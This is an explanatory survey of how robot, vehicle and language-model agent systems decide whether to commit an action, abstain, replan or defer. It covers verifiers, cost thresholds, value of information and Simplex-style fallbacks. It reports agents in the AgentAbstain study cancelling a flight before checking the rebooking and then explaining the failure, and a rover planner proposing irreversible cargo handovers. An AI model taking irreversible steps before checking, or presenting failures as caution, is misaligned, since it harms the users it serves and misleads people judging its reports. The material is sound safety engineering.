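# When a controller or planner should decline to act: rules for abstaining and replanning, and what deferral costs

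## What it means to commit an action, and the alternatives to committing

Many robots, driverless vehicles and software agents use two components to decide what to do next. The proposer suggests an action or a plan. It may be a motion planner, a learned policy or a large language model, and nobody needs to trust it. The verifier accepts or rejects the suggestion before the machine carries it out. Designers then need a rule for whether the machine should commit the action, which means releasing it for execution, or instead gather more evidence, plan again, ask a person or stop.

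*Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated rover at a base near the Moon's south pole, where a language model plans the rover's work. The rover arrives at a stand with cargo in its gripper, and the model proposes handing the cargo over before the rover has looked to see whether the stand is free. In this mission, a return container occupies the stand. The rover has no skill for taking cargo back after a handover, so the handover is irreversible, meaning that the system cannot undo its effects with the actions it has.

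Committing here means opening the gripper, and every other choice is a deferral. The rover can sense first, by reading the serial plate of whatever stands there. It can replan, by discarding the handover and having the model make another proposal, such as moving the container to a different stand. It can ask people on Earth, who need about five minutes to reply. Or it can abstain, which means it stops seeking an action for this decision and runs its fallback, the behaviour that takes over when the system commits nothing new. The rover's fallback is a safe hold, while a car might brake and a drone might hover.

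Huang and colleagues measured the effects of committing too early. Under a permissive rule, which allows any step unless the system knows its preconditions are false, the rover carried out all 21 irreversible actions that came up when knowledge was incomplete, and eight were hazardous. Six of those eight were handovers onto the occupied stand, and each left the cargo on the ground, where the rover cannot pick it up. That rate overstates the everyday danger, since six of the eight hazards came from runs in which the experimenters had inserted the premature action themselves.

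Checking first took one plate read of 5.7 seconds in 17 of 19 cases. But a plate read needs an empty gripper, and in one mission the gripper already held the cargo. Putting the cargo back, reading the plate and picking the cargo up again took 483 to 495 seconds. All of that time counts as deferral cost, which is everything lost by not committing now, including time, task success and human attention, plus any new hazard that waiting creates.

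*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of roughly 150 verifiers for robots, defines a verifier as a mapping from a context and a candidate behaviour to a score. The score may come from a person, a written rule, a trained model, or signals inside the policy, such as its uncertainty. The survey finds that high scores are less informative about the task when they come earlier and take fewer resources to produce. Robots often need early scores anyway, because a single wrong action can ruin the task or damage the hardware.

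### The four outcomes of a check

A proposed action is either safe or unsafe, and the verifier either accepts or rejects it. Accepting a safe action is a correct acceptance, and rejecting an unsafe one is a correct rejection. Accepting an unsafe action is a false acceptance, and rejecting a safe one is a false rejection.

*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) gives real counts from language-model agents doing customer service in a simulated shop. When an agent reported a job complete, a verifier accepted or rejected the report. The verifier was the agent's own model, which was given at most the last eight messages and had no access to the shop's database. A hidden scoring program determined which results were correct. "Invalid" results here correspond to "unsafe" ones. The verifier rejected 16 of 92 correct results and 83 of 131 invalid ones. There were 137 invalid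 results in all, but the published error rates imply that six of those runs ended without a report of completion. These figures assume that all 92 correct runs ended with a report.

| | Result correct | Result invalid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 76 (correct acceptance) | 48 (false acceptance) | 124 |
| Rejected | 16 (false rejection) | 83 (correct rejection) | 99 |
| Total | 92 | 131 | 223 |

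Two numbers summarise what such a system does. Coverage is the share of proposals that the system commits: 124 of 223, or 56%. Selective risk is the rate of bad outcomes among committed proposals only: 48 of 124, or 39%. With no verifier, coverage would have been 100% and the risk 131 of 223, or 59%. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the general form for a classifier $f$ and a selection function $g$, where $g(x)=1$ means "accept" and $g(x)=0$ means "decline". With $\ell$ as the loss from a wrong answer,

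$$\text{coverage} = E[g(x)], \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{E[\ell(f(x),y)\,g(x)]}{E[g(x)]}.$$

Selective risk is easy to confuse with the false acceptance rate, which divides the same 48 errors by the 131 invalid results and comes to 37%. The false rejection rate is 16 of 92, or 17%. Both error rates describe the verifier alone, whereas coverage and selective risk also depend on the proposer. Suppose a better agent produced 1,000 results, 100 of them invalid, and the verifier's error rates stayed the same. The verifier would accept about 743 correct results and 37 invalid ones, so selective risk would fall from 39% to about 5% even though the verifier had not improved. It would also reject about 157 correct results and 63 invalid ones. About seven in ten rejections would be mistakes, so people handling the rejections might reasonably conclude that the verifier had got worse.

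Neither coverage nor selective risk means much alone. A verifier that rejects everything has zero coverage, and its selective risk is undefined because it is zero divided by zero. Otherwise, a stricter threshold usually lowers both risk and coverage. Geifman and El-Yaniv took an image classifier that was right about 93.5% of the time and, by declining roughly a fifth of the test images, reduced the error on the rest to 0.9%. How much risk falls for a given loss of coverage depends on how well the confidence score ranks good proposals above bad ones. On a harder image set, at 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% with one score and more than 20% with another.

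In the shop experiment, the verifier ran after the agent had acted, which the table does not show. A rejection therefore withheld only the report of success, and any refund or cancellation the agent had already made could still stand.

### Declining to answer and declining to act

*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) points out that most research on selective classification treats abstention as "do not answer". That definition is almost sufficient for labeling, since a scan that a classifier declines to label is still the same scan when a radiologist opens it. Physical systems and agents that change records can't count on their situation staying the same while a decision is deferred.

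Declining to act is itself an action with consequences. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a study of reasoning in language models, partly reflects this by adding abstention to the model's possible actions, as a step that ends the run, triggers a fallback and earns a fixed reward. A fixed reward is reasonable for an unfinished piece of text but suits a vehicle poorly, because the value of the fallback depends on where the vehicle is and how fast it is moving. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, gives the example of a driverless car in dense fog, which can slow down or stop when its uncertainty is high. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer stop. A verifier would be correct to reject the next command to accelerate,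 but this would not prevent the crash. Declining protects a system only inside its recoverable set, the states from which the fallback can keep it safe indefinitely.

The state also changes while the system waits. Hobbs and colleagues recount how a student pilot passed out in an F-16 in May 2016 and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another jet, had time for three radio calls. At the third, an automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At that speed, a judgment made a few seconds ago is based on a situation that has since changed. To prove safety, Huang and colleagues have to assume that nothing changes between the last sensor reading and the start of the action.

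Waiting can also make the alternatives to committing unavailable. In the rover missions, Earth set below the horizon 925 seconds after the start, and a request to Earth took 308.5 seconds, so the rover had to send it by 616.5 seconds. In one run the planner proposed the request at 723.5 seconds, which was too late, and the rover went into a hold.

A third difference, which at first seems to favour the system, is that a planner can produce another plan, whereas a classifier that declines its best label usually has nothing else to offer. Coverage then splits into two quantities, the share of proposals that the system commits and the share of decisions that end in some commitment, and these can differ widely. Under a rule that required verified preconditions before irreversible steps, Huang and colleagues' rover withheld all 23 irreversible actions that came up on incomplete knowledge, so its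 coverage on those proposals was zero. It still completed 5 of 7 deliveries to the occupied stand, against 2 of 9 under the permissive rule. But the verifier can also make an error on each replacement. If a proposer produced only invalid results, the shop verifier would accept at least one of three about 75% of the time, assuming its errors were independent. They probably are not, and the rate could be higher or lower for a proposer that repeats one mistake in new wording.

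Finally, errors accumulate over a trajectory. A collision ends the drive, whereas a mislabelled image does not affect the next one. If errors are independent, a selective risk of 1% per committed action gives a 63% chance of at least one unsafe action in 100. Keeping that chance to 1% requires a risk of about 0.01% per action. False rejections also accumulate. With the shop verifier's 17% rate applied at every step, only about 15% of ten-step tasks would finish without a false rejection, even if every proposal were sound. Independence is a crude assumption here too, since each committed action affects which states, and so which proposals, come next.

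Because actions come in sequence, an agent can also miss the point at which it should abstain. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave software agents tasks in which something made the requested action wrong. They sorted the agents' tools into lookup tools, which only read, verify tools, which check a condition, and commit tools, which change something. In 37% of the task pairs, the reason to stop appeared only after the agent had started using tools. Some agents, told to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure, cancelled first, found no suitable seat, and then explained that the rebooking had failed. Liu and colleagues call this post-hoc abstention. Anyone scoring only the final message would mistake it for caution, even though the agent had left the traveller without a flight.

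### Three origins

The oldest relevant literature is in pattern recognition, where researchers gave classifiers a "reject option". Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, trace it to 1970 papers by Chow and Hellman. Rabanser traces it to a 1957 paper by Chow, the source of Chow's rule, which sets the threshold according to the penalty for a rejection. Researchers in this field distinguish two reasons to decline a case, which are that it is ambiguous or that it is unlike anything in the training data. Coverage and selective risk also come from this literature, as does a measure of combined quality that counts correct acceptances and correct rejections together. By this measure, the shop verifier scores 159 of 223, or 71%. The measure gives false acceptances and false rejections the same weight, which is hard to defend when a false acceptance drops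 the cargo and a false rejection loses six seconds.

Control engineers had complex controllers that performed well but that nobody could fully verify, and simple ones that they trusted. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, describes the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated normal controller is meant to stay within the range of flight that a secondary controller, based on the older 747's control laws, can keep stable. In the Simplex architecture, Sha's general scheme for such pairs, the check tests whether the system would still be within its stability margin after a command. Any command that passes is accepted without proof that it is correct, since such proof may be impossible. In the account of Simplex in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026), the decision module switches back to the high-performance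 controller once the system has recovered. The proposer can also be a person, as the pilot was in the F-16.

AI planning contributed execution monitoring, which compares what happens with what the plan assumed, and replanning when the two disagree. Huang and colleagues describe how planners of this type, such as the K-replanner of 2011, assume values for unknown facts, plan as though those values were true, execute until an observation contradicts the plan, and plan again. Spacecraft software has been more conservative. It runs procedures that engineers validated before launch, and when a fault falls outside them, it enters a safe hold and waits for ground controllers. The replanners' guarantees of reaching the goal relied on the assumption that no action leads to a dead end, so a wrong guess meant only a delay and another round of planning. That assumption fails when cargo is lying on the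 lunar surface, out of the gripper's reach.

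## Working out when deferral is worth its price

Spending 5.7 seconds reading a plate is clearly worthwhile if it stops the lunar rover from dropping cargo it can never retrieve. Whether the same check is worth 490 seconds is harder to judge. The answer depends on the probability $p$ that the action causes harm, the loss $L$ if it does, and the loss $d$ from deferring, with $L$ and $d$ in the same unit.

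In the simplest case, deferring costs $d$ whether or not the action would have been safe. Committing costs $pL$ on average, so the system should commit only if

$$pL < d, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad p < \frac{d}{L}.$$

Chow's rule, applied to actions instead of labels, is to act only when the expected cost of acting is lower than the cost of deferring. The standard reference is *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). If a collision costs 1,000 and a stop costs 5, the system should commit only when the probability of a collision is below 0.5%. This threshold is a ratio of two costs, which *Removable Defects* (2026) calls "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant". The same robot with the same planner therefore needs a stricter threshold in a hospital corridor than in an empty warehouse.

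The deferral cost has to include any benefit the system gives up by deferring. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) covers agents that turn questions about medical records into database queries. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores $-\lambda$ and a withheld one scores 0, so the agent should answer only if its probability of being right is at least $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, or about 91% when $\lambda = 10$. This is Chow's rule again, with a deferral cost of 1 point and an error penalty of $1+\lambda$ points, both measured against a correct answer.

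Deferral can also cost more in some situations than in others, and then the designer needs a table of costs. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, used this one for a robot that receives instructions in ordinary language:

| | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The robot estimates the probability of each column and picks the row with the lowest expected cost. Suppose it knows an instruction is either clear or unsafe, and assigns probability $p$ to unsafe. Executing costs $20p$, asking costs $(1-p)+2p = 1+p$, and refusing costs $4(1-p)$. The robot should therefore execute when $p$ is below 1/19, refuse when it is above 3/5, and ask in between. Raising the cost of executing an unsafe instruction above 20 lowers the first threshold but not the second, so the robot asks more often and executes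 less often.

Derner fitted the probability estimates on household instructions and tested them on 441 others, using three small language models, each with and without a reasoning step. The gate's average cost was 0.28 per instruction, compared with 0.57 when the models were only given the cost table in their prompt. In two unfamiliar robot settings, the gate did significantly better than that prompt in only two of the six configurations. It also needed eleven model calls per decision instead of one, and the cost table does not include these calls.

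### When nobody can name a price

Sometimes the two costs have no common unit, as with injuries and minutes. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) compares Chow's cost-based model with two models that don't require a cost for rejection. The bounded-risk model, which the paper calls "bounded-improvement", maximises coverage while keeping selective risk under a limit, so it suits a system whose regulator has set a tolerable rate of harm. The bounded-coverage model minimises selective risk while keeping coverage above a floor, which suits a system with a fixed supply of help. For example, if operators can review only one decision in ten, the system has to make the other nine itself, and the designer can only choose which nine.

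Franc and colleagues proved that all three models lead to the same kind of rule. The system commits when the expected loss is below a threshold, declines when it is above, and may have to randomise when the two are equal. The models lead to this rule because, if a system commits to a riskier proposal while declining a safer one, swapping the two lowers the risk and leaves coverage unchanged.

Suppose the proposals' probabilities of harm are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Committing every proposal below a threshold $t$ gives a coverage of $t$ and a selective risk of $t/2$. A 1% limit on selective risk therefore sets the threshold at 2%, so the riskiest committed action has twice the probability of harm that the limit specifies, because the limit applies to the average. A coverage floor of 90% sets the threshold at 90% and gives a selective risk of 45%.

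Both models still imply a judgement about how much worse harm is than a deferral. Under Chow's rule, a threshold of 2% corresponds to harm being 50 times as bad as a deferral, and a threshold of 90% to harm being barely worse. Whoever sets the limit or the floor should work out this implied ratio and check that they agree with it.

The models differ in what they need from the verifier. Chow's rule compares $p$ with a fixed number, so $p$ has to be accurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. The two bounded models need only a verifier that ranks proposals correctly and held-out examples for setting the threshold. Conformal calibration can set that threshold with a statistical guarantee.

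Confidence scores can also rank cases poorly. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* proves that raising the confidence threshold never lowers accuracy on the accepted cases if and only if no band of scores is more accurate than the cases above it as a whole. On film ratings split by date, a confidence score based on the number of past observations broke this condition as often as a random score did, because many of the observations predated a change in tastes.

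A useful test is to compare the verifier with a rule that declines equally often at random. In the simulated retail market of *ACT, WAIT, or EXPERIMENT* (2026), a pricing system that abstained when unsure caused harm of 0.04 per evaluation, compared with 0.05 for the random rule and 0.36 for always acting. Nearly all the reduction in harm came from acting less often, and the system gave up profit to achieve it.

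### Paying for another plan

If the proposer can produce another plan, $d$ is no longer a given number, because the next plan may need replacing too. Deciding when to stop replanning is then an optimal-stopping problem.

Suppose each new plan has a probability of harm $p$ drawn evenly from between 0 and 1, independently of earlier plans, and the verifier can see $p$ exactly. Harm costs $L = 1000$ and each plan costs $c = 5$. The system commits the first plan with $p$ below a threshold $t$. A plan passes with probability $t$, so the system needs $1/t$ plans on average. The plan that passes has an average $p$ of $t/2$. The expected total cost is

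$$C(t) = \frac{c}{t} + \frac{Lt}{2}.$$

Setting the derivative $-c/t^2 + L/2$ to zero gives

$$t^* = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{L}} = \sqrt{\frac{2\times 5}{1000}} = 0.1, \qquad C(t^*) = \sqrt{2cL} = 100.$$

| Threshold | Plans needed | Planning cost | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 200 | 1,000 | 2.5 | 1,002.5 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 100 | 25 | 125 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 25 | 100 | 125 |
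| 0.5 | 2 | 10 | 250 | 260 |

The top row shows the easy mistake of using the cost of one replan, 5, as $d$ in Chow's rule. Rejecting a plan commits the system to the whole search that follows, which costs 100 on average even if every later choice is optimal. With $d = 100$, Chow's rule gives the correct threshold of 0.1.

Abstaining is better than replanning only if it costs less than 100. Let $A$ be the cost of abstaining. After making one more plan, the system can commit it at an expected cost of $1000p$ or abstain at a cost of $A$, whichever is less. For any $A$ up to 1,000, having that choice saves an average of $A^2/2000$ compared with abstaining immediately. The plan costs 5, so the saving equals the cost when $A = 100$. If $A$ is 60, the plan saves only 1.8, so the system should abstain. If $A$ is 200, it saves 20, so the system should replan.

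This is a case of the Pandora's box problem from economics, which Weitzman solved in the 1970s. Each box has an opening cost and a hidden reward drawn from a known distribution. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) applies the problem to language models that generate several answers, using a threshold at which the expected gain from one more answer equals its cost. Weitzman's solution also covers boxes that differ, such as a fast learned planner and a slow optimiser. *Pandora's AI Model Routing Box* (2026) describes the procedure, which computes this threshold, called the "reservation price", for every box, opens boxes from the highest price down, and stops once the best reward so far exceeds every remaining price.

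Real plans are often not independent draws, and a real verifier can misjudge any of them. Replanning can also fail to help. In *Should I Replan?* (2026), teams of simulated robots moved along planned paths while an obstacle got in the way. Replanning at a random moment brought almost no benefit and in rare cases made things worse, even though the planner was optimal and the comparison left out computing time. The obstacle could disrupt the new plan more than the old one, and robots in the middle of an action had to finish it before the new plan could start. In the example, replanning at a cost of 5 gains very little if the next plan is no better than the last.

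### Deferring now or one step later

In many tasks, a system can defer at every step. Methods for "learning to defer" train a system to pass decisions to a human expert when its own are unreliable, but most evaluate each decision separately. *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) instead compares deferring now with delaying deferral by one step.

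Let $V_{\text{expert}}(s,t)$ be the expected total reward from time $t$ onwards if the expert acts now in state $s$, and $V_{\text{machine}}(s,t)$ the same if the machine acts now. Both values assume that the system may still defer at any later step. With a constant cost $c$ for a deferral, the system defers when

$$P\big(V_{\text{machine}}(s,t) < V_{\text{expert}}(s,t) - c\big) > \tau.$$

The probability reflects uncertainty about how the patient or process behaves. Joshi and colleagues use recorded data to fit a distribution over possible models of it, and allow the dynamics to change over time. They sample many models, compute both values in each, and calculate the share of models in which deferring now has the higher value. They work backwards from the last step because the value of acting now depends on later deferrals.

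One of their tests had eight states and 15 steps. Every state gave a reward of 1 except state 6, which gave −5. The machine made its mistakes in states 2, 3 and 4, where the reward was still 1, and these mistakes made state 6 more likely later. With no penalty for deferring, a version that considered only the immediate reward deferred in state 6, too late to avoid the negative reward, while the full method deferred in the earlier states. At its best setting, the full method earned 8.0 and deferred about half the time, compared with 5.5 for the expert alone and −1.8 for the machine alone.

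Looking ahead mattered much less in a diabetes simulator, where the effects of treatment appear quickly. The full method scored 36.9 there, and the short-sighted version scored 36.8. On records of HIV patients, the full method deferred only 34% of the time and scored 14.8, about the same as the expert's 14.1. Its score fell to 9.3 when it used one sampled model instead of many, so much of the benefit on those records came from allowing for the chance that the model might be wrong.

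Unlike Chow's rule, a rule based on the threshold $\tau$ counts the models in which deferring is better but ignores how much better. Suppose the machine does slightly better in 18 of 20 sampled models and disastrously worse in the other two. Deferring is better in only 10% of the models, so with $\tau$ at 50% the system would not defer. Averaging the difference in value across the models would fix this weakness, provided someone can assign a value to the disastrous outcomes.

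### Paying for a check

The value of gathering evidence before acting depends on what the system would do with the answer. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) includes a simple example in which one of several boxes contains a prize. An agent can guess at once or look inside a box first, but each look multiplies the prize by a factor below 1. With two boxes, one look reveals which box holds the prize. If the factor is 0.9, the agent should look unless it is already more than 90% sure which box that is.

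Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, built a gate for software agents that keep memories between sessions. In their example, an agent stored a shipping address sixty days ago. The agent can reasonably use the address unchecked to send some printed documents, but should confirm it before sending something valuable. The memory is the same in both cases, so a score based only on the memory can't give the right answer for both.

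An obvious way to score a check is by how much it should reduce the risk of the proposed action. Wang and colleagues point out that this expected reduction is always zero. If there is a 20% chance that the address is out of date, the average over all possible results of the check is still 20%, since good and bad news balance. A check is valuable only if some result would change what the agent does. Their score therefore starts from the cost of stopping now,

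$$V_{\text{stop}}(b) = \min\{R(b), \kappa\},$$

where $b$ is the agent's current belief, $R(b)$ the expected loss from proceeding and $\kappa$ a penalty for abstaining. (The gate also refuses to proceed if the expected loss or the probability of serious harm exceeds a set limit.) The value of information from a check $q$ with price $C(q)$ is

$$\text{VOI}(q) = V_{\text{stop}}(b) - \big[\lambda C(q) + E\,V_{\text{stop}}(b')\big],$$

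where $b'$ is the belief after the result and $\lambda$ converts the price into units of loss.

Suppose an agent must decide whether to ship to an address that has a 20% chance of being out of date. A wrong delivery costs \$100, abstaining costs \$10, and a check costs \$1 and is right 90% of the time. Shipping unchecked costs \$20 on average, so without a check the agent would abstain. The check confirms the address 74% of the time, which lowers the chance of an error to 2.7%, and the agent then ships at an expected cost of \$2.70. If the check doesn't confirm the address, the agent abstains. The expected total is $1 + 0.74\times 2.70 + 0.26\times 10$, or about \$5.60, so checking saves \$4.40 on average compared with abstaining immediately.

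Repeating the calculation for other losses gives three ranges. Below \$20 the agent should ship unchecked, and between \$20 and \$320 it should check. Above \$320 it should abstain without checking, because a check that is wrong 10% of the time cannot provide enough reassurance for a very valuable parcel. The agent would need a better check, and finding the cheapest sufficient one is a separate problem when a step is irreversible.

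The gate also sends the agent back to replan when the probability that a required fact is false reaches 95%. It returns the evidence, and the agent may propose something else. This rule is separate from the gate's calculation, which weighs the consequences of checking and abstaining but not of replanning.

Wang and colleagues tested the gate in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment with tools for messaging and device settings, where changes to the world had made many memories wrong. Agents that always proceeded took harmful actions in 67% of cases, and running the available checks in order of increasing cost reduced this to 24%. The gate let through none of the harmful actions and all of the safe ones. Its checks had an average cost of 1.22 per task, compared with 1.84 for a version that chose its checks in advance. Total harm was still 7% because agents sometimes proposed the wrong action,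 which the gate does not check for.

Results were weaker in AppWorld, a second environment, where the test used only the gate's decision core. Harmful actions fell from 19% to 8% of cases, but task success fell from 35.5% to 28%.

Lookahead and calibration both had a large effect. Sometimes two checks would change the decision only in combination. In development tests, having the gate look two checks ahead raised the share of safe actions it allowed from 17% to 100%. When the gate used raw confidence scores as probabilities, without calibration, it allowed harmful actions in 66% of cases, almost as often as with no gate.

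### The option value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that an irreversible choice, such as building on wild land, can be worth delaying even when its expected value is positive. If better information is on its way, keeping the choice open has a value that a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out.

Suppose a robot is about to drill a hole that is worth 100 in the right place and loses 100 in the wrong place, and the robot is 60% sure that the place is right. Drilling now is worth $0.6\times 100 - 0.4\times 100 = 20$, which is better than never drilling, worth 0. The robot could instead wait one period, which loses 10, for a scan that shows whether the place is right. It would then drill only if the place is right, so waiting for the scan is worth $0.6\times 100 - 10 = 50$. Waiting without the scan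 would be worth only $20 - 10 = 10$. The option value is therefore $50 - 10 = 40$, which is the expected loss that the scan avoids.

This value depends on the drilling being irreversible. If the robot were instead placing a clamp that it could remove next period at no loss, acting now would be worth $0.6\times 100 = 60$, more than the 50 from waiting. A designer who compares only "act" with "never act" will commit to irreversible steps too early. Always waiting, however, wastes time when a step can be reversed.

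Waiting can also remove options, as when Earth set below the rover's horizon. In *When to Commit and When to Defer*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) model decisions in which information improves while some actions expire. They prove that if the expected gain from better information is at least as large as the loss from delay, the system can safely hold back actions that will remain available. For the drill, the gain is 40 and the loss is 10. Meanwhile, the system should decide on the actions about to expire, which may mean declining them.

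In an inventory simulation, a cheap supplier stopped taking orders before an updated demand forecast arrived, while a more expensive one stayed open. A learning program that had to wait for the forecast before ordering from the expensive supplier earned 132.5 more on average than one that could order from both at once. When late orders carried a surcharge, ordering early from the expensive supplier became worthwhile once the surcharge reached about 0.54 per unit.

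### When the stated loss is wrong

All of these calculations need a value for $L$, which is usually the least certain number in them. Derner describes the cost table as a stated preference, not an estimate. Wang and colleagues note that someone has to set the losses by hand where the environment has no signal for them, and that their simulators leave out reputational damage and delayed effects.

Under Chow's rule, the system defers when the probability of harm exceeds $d/L$, so doubling the estimate of $L$ halves the threshold. The effect on average cost depends on how likely the proposals are to cause harm. Suppose $d = 100$, the true $L$ is 1,000, and the probabilities of harm are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The correct threshold of 10% gives an average cost of 95 per proposal. If the designer overstates $L$ tenfold, the threshold falls to 1% and the average cost rises only to 99. If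 the designer understates it tenfold, the system acts on every proposal and the average cost rises to 500.

The result reverses for a good proposer, where overstating $L$ is the worse mistake. If every proposal has a 2% chance of harm, the correct rule commits them all at an average cost of 20, while the overstated $L$ makes the system decline them all at a cost of 100. Replanning reduces the effect of the error, because the threshold then varies with the square root of $L$. In the earlier example, a tenfold mistake in either direction raises the total from 100 to about 174.

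In their experiments, Wang and colleagues kept the action and the evidence the same and changed only the size of the loss. At the high setting, the gate checked 63% of cases and never allowed a harmful action. At the medium setting, it checked 16% and allowed a harmful action in 64% of cases. Rating a high-loss action as medium would therefore have removed almost all the protection.

In Derner's two unfamiliar robot settings, the average loss stayed between 0.05 and 0.09 as the loss assigned to an unsafe execution, $L$, rose from 5 to 100 and the threshold between clear and unsafe instructions fell from 25% to 1%. Derner scored each version with the same $L$ it had used to decide, so these results don't directly measure the effect of a wrong $L$. They do suggest that few instructions fell between those thresholds, and a wrong $L$ affects only those instructions.

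Coarse confidence scores can put a large share of cases right at the threshold. Derner also tried a simpler gate based on ten votes from the model. For one model, the votes were unanimous on 98% of the instructions used for fitting. After a unanimous vote of "clear", the gate calculated an expected loss of 1.06 for executing and 1.00 for asking, so it asked about every clear instruction. Lowering the loss assigned to an unsafe execution from 20 to 18 would have reduced the expected loss of executing to 0.99, and the gate would have executed every instruction with such a vote. Nobody can state the loss from an accident to within 10%, so a team should recompute its stored decisions across the full range of losses it considers plausible before relying on any of them.

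## Making sure that declining is safe

Weighing the downsides of deferral only makes sense while the machine is inside its recoverable set, because rejecting an action outside that set doesn't protect the machine. A useful verifier therefore has to test whether the fallback would still work from the state the proposed action leads to.

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two sets of states. The constraint set contains every state that currently breaks no rule, such as every state in which a car has not hit a wall. The safe set is the part of the constraint set from which the machine can keep obeying the rule indefinitely, using its brakes and motors. For a car that can brake at $a$ and is a distance $d$ from the wall, the highest safe speed is $\sqrt{2ad}$. At 10 m from the wall with braking of 5 m/s², the limit is 10 m/s. A car doing 12 m/s at that point has not yet broken the rule, but even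 if it brakes fully at once, it will hit the wall at 6.6 m/s.

### Recoverable sets and the Simplex architecture

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define the recoverable set for one particular fallback. Let $\beta(s)$ be the fallback's command in state $s$, $f(s,a)$ the state one time step after command $a$, and $U$ the set of unsafe states. The recoverable set $R$ is the largest set for which

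$$s \in R \;\Rightarrow\; f(s,\beta(s)) \in R, \qquad R \cap U = \emptyset.$$

If the machine is in the recoverable set $R$, the fallback keeps it there, and every state in $R$ is safe. $R$ depends on both the fallback and the machine. For example, a rover whose fallback can only brake has a different recoverable set from the same rover with a fallback that can also swerve.

In the Simplex architecture, an advanced controller proposes commands, a baseline controller is the fallback, and a decision module is the verifier. The decision module rejects a command if the next state, $f(s,a)$, would lie outside $R$, and the baseline controller then takes over.

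For example, a rover that is travelling at 2 m/s and brakes at 1 m/s² needs 2 m to stop. An obstacle is 2.3 m away, and the decision module checks every 0.1 seconds. Holding speed for one step would leave 2.1 m, which is enough, so the module accepts the command. Holding speed for another step would leave only 1.9 m, so the module rejects that command. The rover brakes with 2.1 m left and stops 10 cm short of the obstacle.

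This check relies on an exact prediction of the next state. If the prediction is uncertain, the module can compute every state the machine might reach in one step and reject the command if any of them lies outside $R$. A cruder method shrinks $R$ in advance by the furthest the machine can move in one step.

### When to hand control back

In traditional Simplex, according to Phan and colleagues, the baseline controller keeps control permanently once it has taken over. This is safe, but it means one rejection can end the mission. Handing control back as soon as the switching condition clears can instead make the two controllers alternate rapidly. The rover would brake for a step, gain a few centimetres of margin, return control to the proposer, then have to brake again. Hobbs and colleagues warn that such chatter can wear out actuators and give passengers a rough ride.

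Phan and colleagues therefore make the condition for returning to the advanced controller stricter than the reverse of the condition for leaving it. One version simulates the advanced controller for a number of steps and returns control only if none of them would trigger another switch. A simpler version waits until the state is at least a set distance from the switching boundary. A poor return rule wastes time or causes rapid switching between controllers, but it doesn't affect safety, because the decision module still checks every command after the handover.

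In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) built a third version, a Simplex controller for a delivery robot. Its decision module waits until the robot is back inside a small region around its path where they have proved the baseline controller stable. Shrinking this region further, by a factor of 0.8 or 0.9, made no systematic difference in simulation because the region was already well inside the recoverable set and provided most of the margin by itself.

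A controller may repeat its mistake when it regains control. Phan and colleagues retrain theirs while the baseline controller is in charge, using the commands the retrained controller would have given. They compared two ways of learning from rejections on a simulated inverted pendulum. One put the baseline's replacement command in the training data, and the other put in the rejected command with a large penalty. Over 1,000 random starting states, controllers trained the first way proposed an unrecoverable command every time, presumably because they had never learned that bad commands are penalized. Controllers trained the second way never did so.

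### Committing a plan together with its fallback

Simplex checks one command at a time, whereas Gatekeeper, an algorithm from the University of Michigan, commits a stretch of plan with a fallback attached to the end. *Autonomy Architectures for Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Under Budget Constraints* (Cherenson, Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) describes a version that works while a robot is still discovering its surroundings. Each round goes as follows.

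1. The planner supplies a nominal trajectory covering the next $T_H$ seconds. It may be unsafe, and the robot may not even be able to follow it exactly.
2. The algorithm picks a switch time $T_S$ between 0 and $T_H$, and simulates the robot following the nominal trajectory until then.
3. From that point it adds a backup trajectory, which takes up to $T_B$ seconds to reach a backup set, a region where the robot can remain safely for as long as necessary.
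4. The two segments together form a candidate. The candidate is valid if it stays inside the space known to be safe for the whole $T_S + T_B$ seconds and ends in the backup set.
5. The algorithm repeats this for other switch times and commits the valid candidate with the longest nominal segment.
6. If no candidate is valid, the robot keeps following the trajectory it committed in an earlier round.

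Suppose a drone replans every second and has just committed to four seconds of flight followed by three seconds of slowing to a hover. A second later, its planner proposes a route behind a building that the drone cannot see past, and no candidate passes. The drone still has three seconds of the old nominal segment left, so the planner can try several more times before the backup segment begins. The rejection slows the drone only if those attempts fail too.

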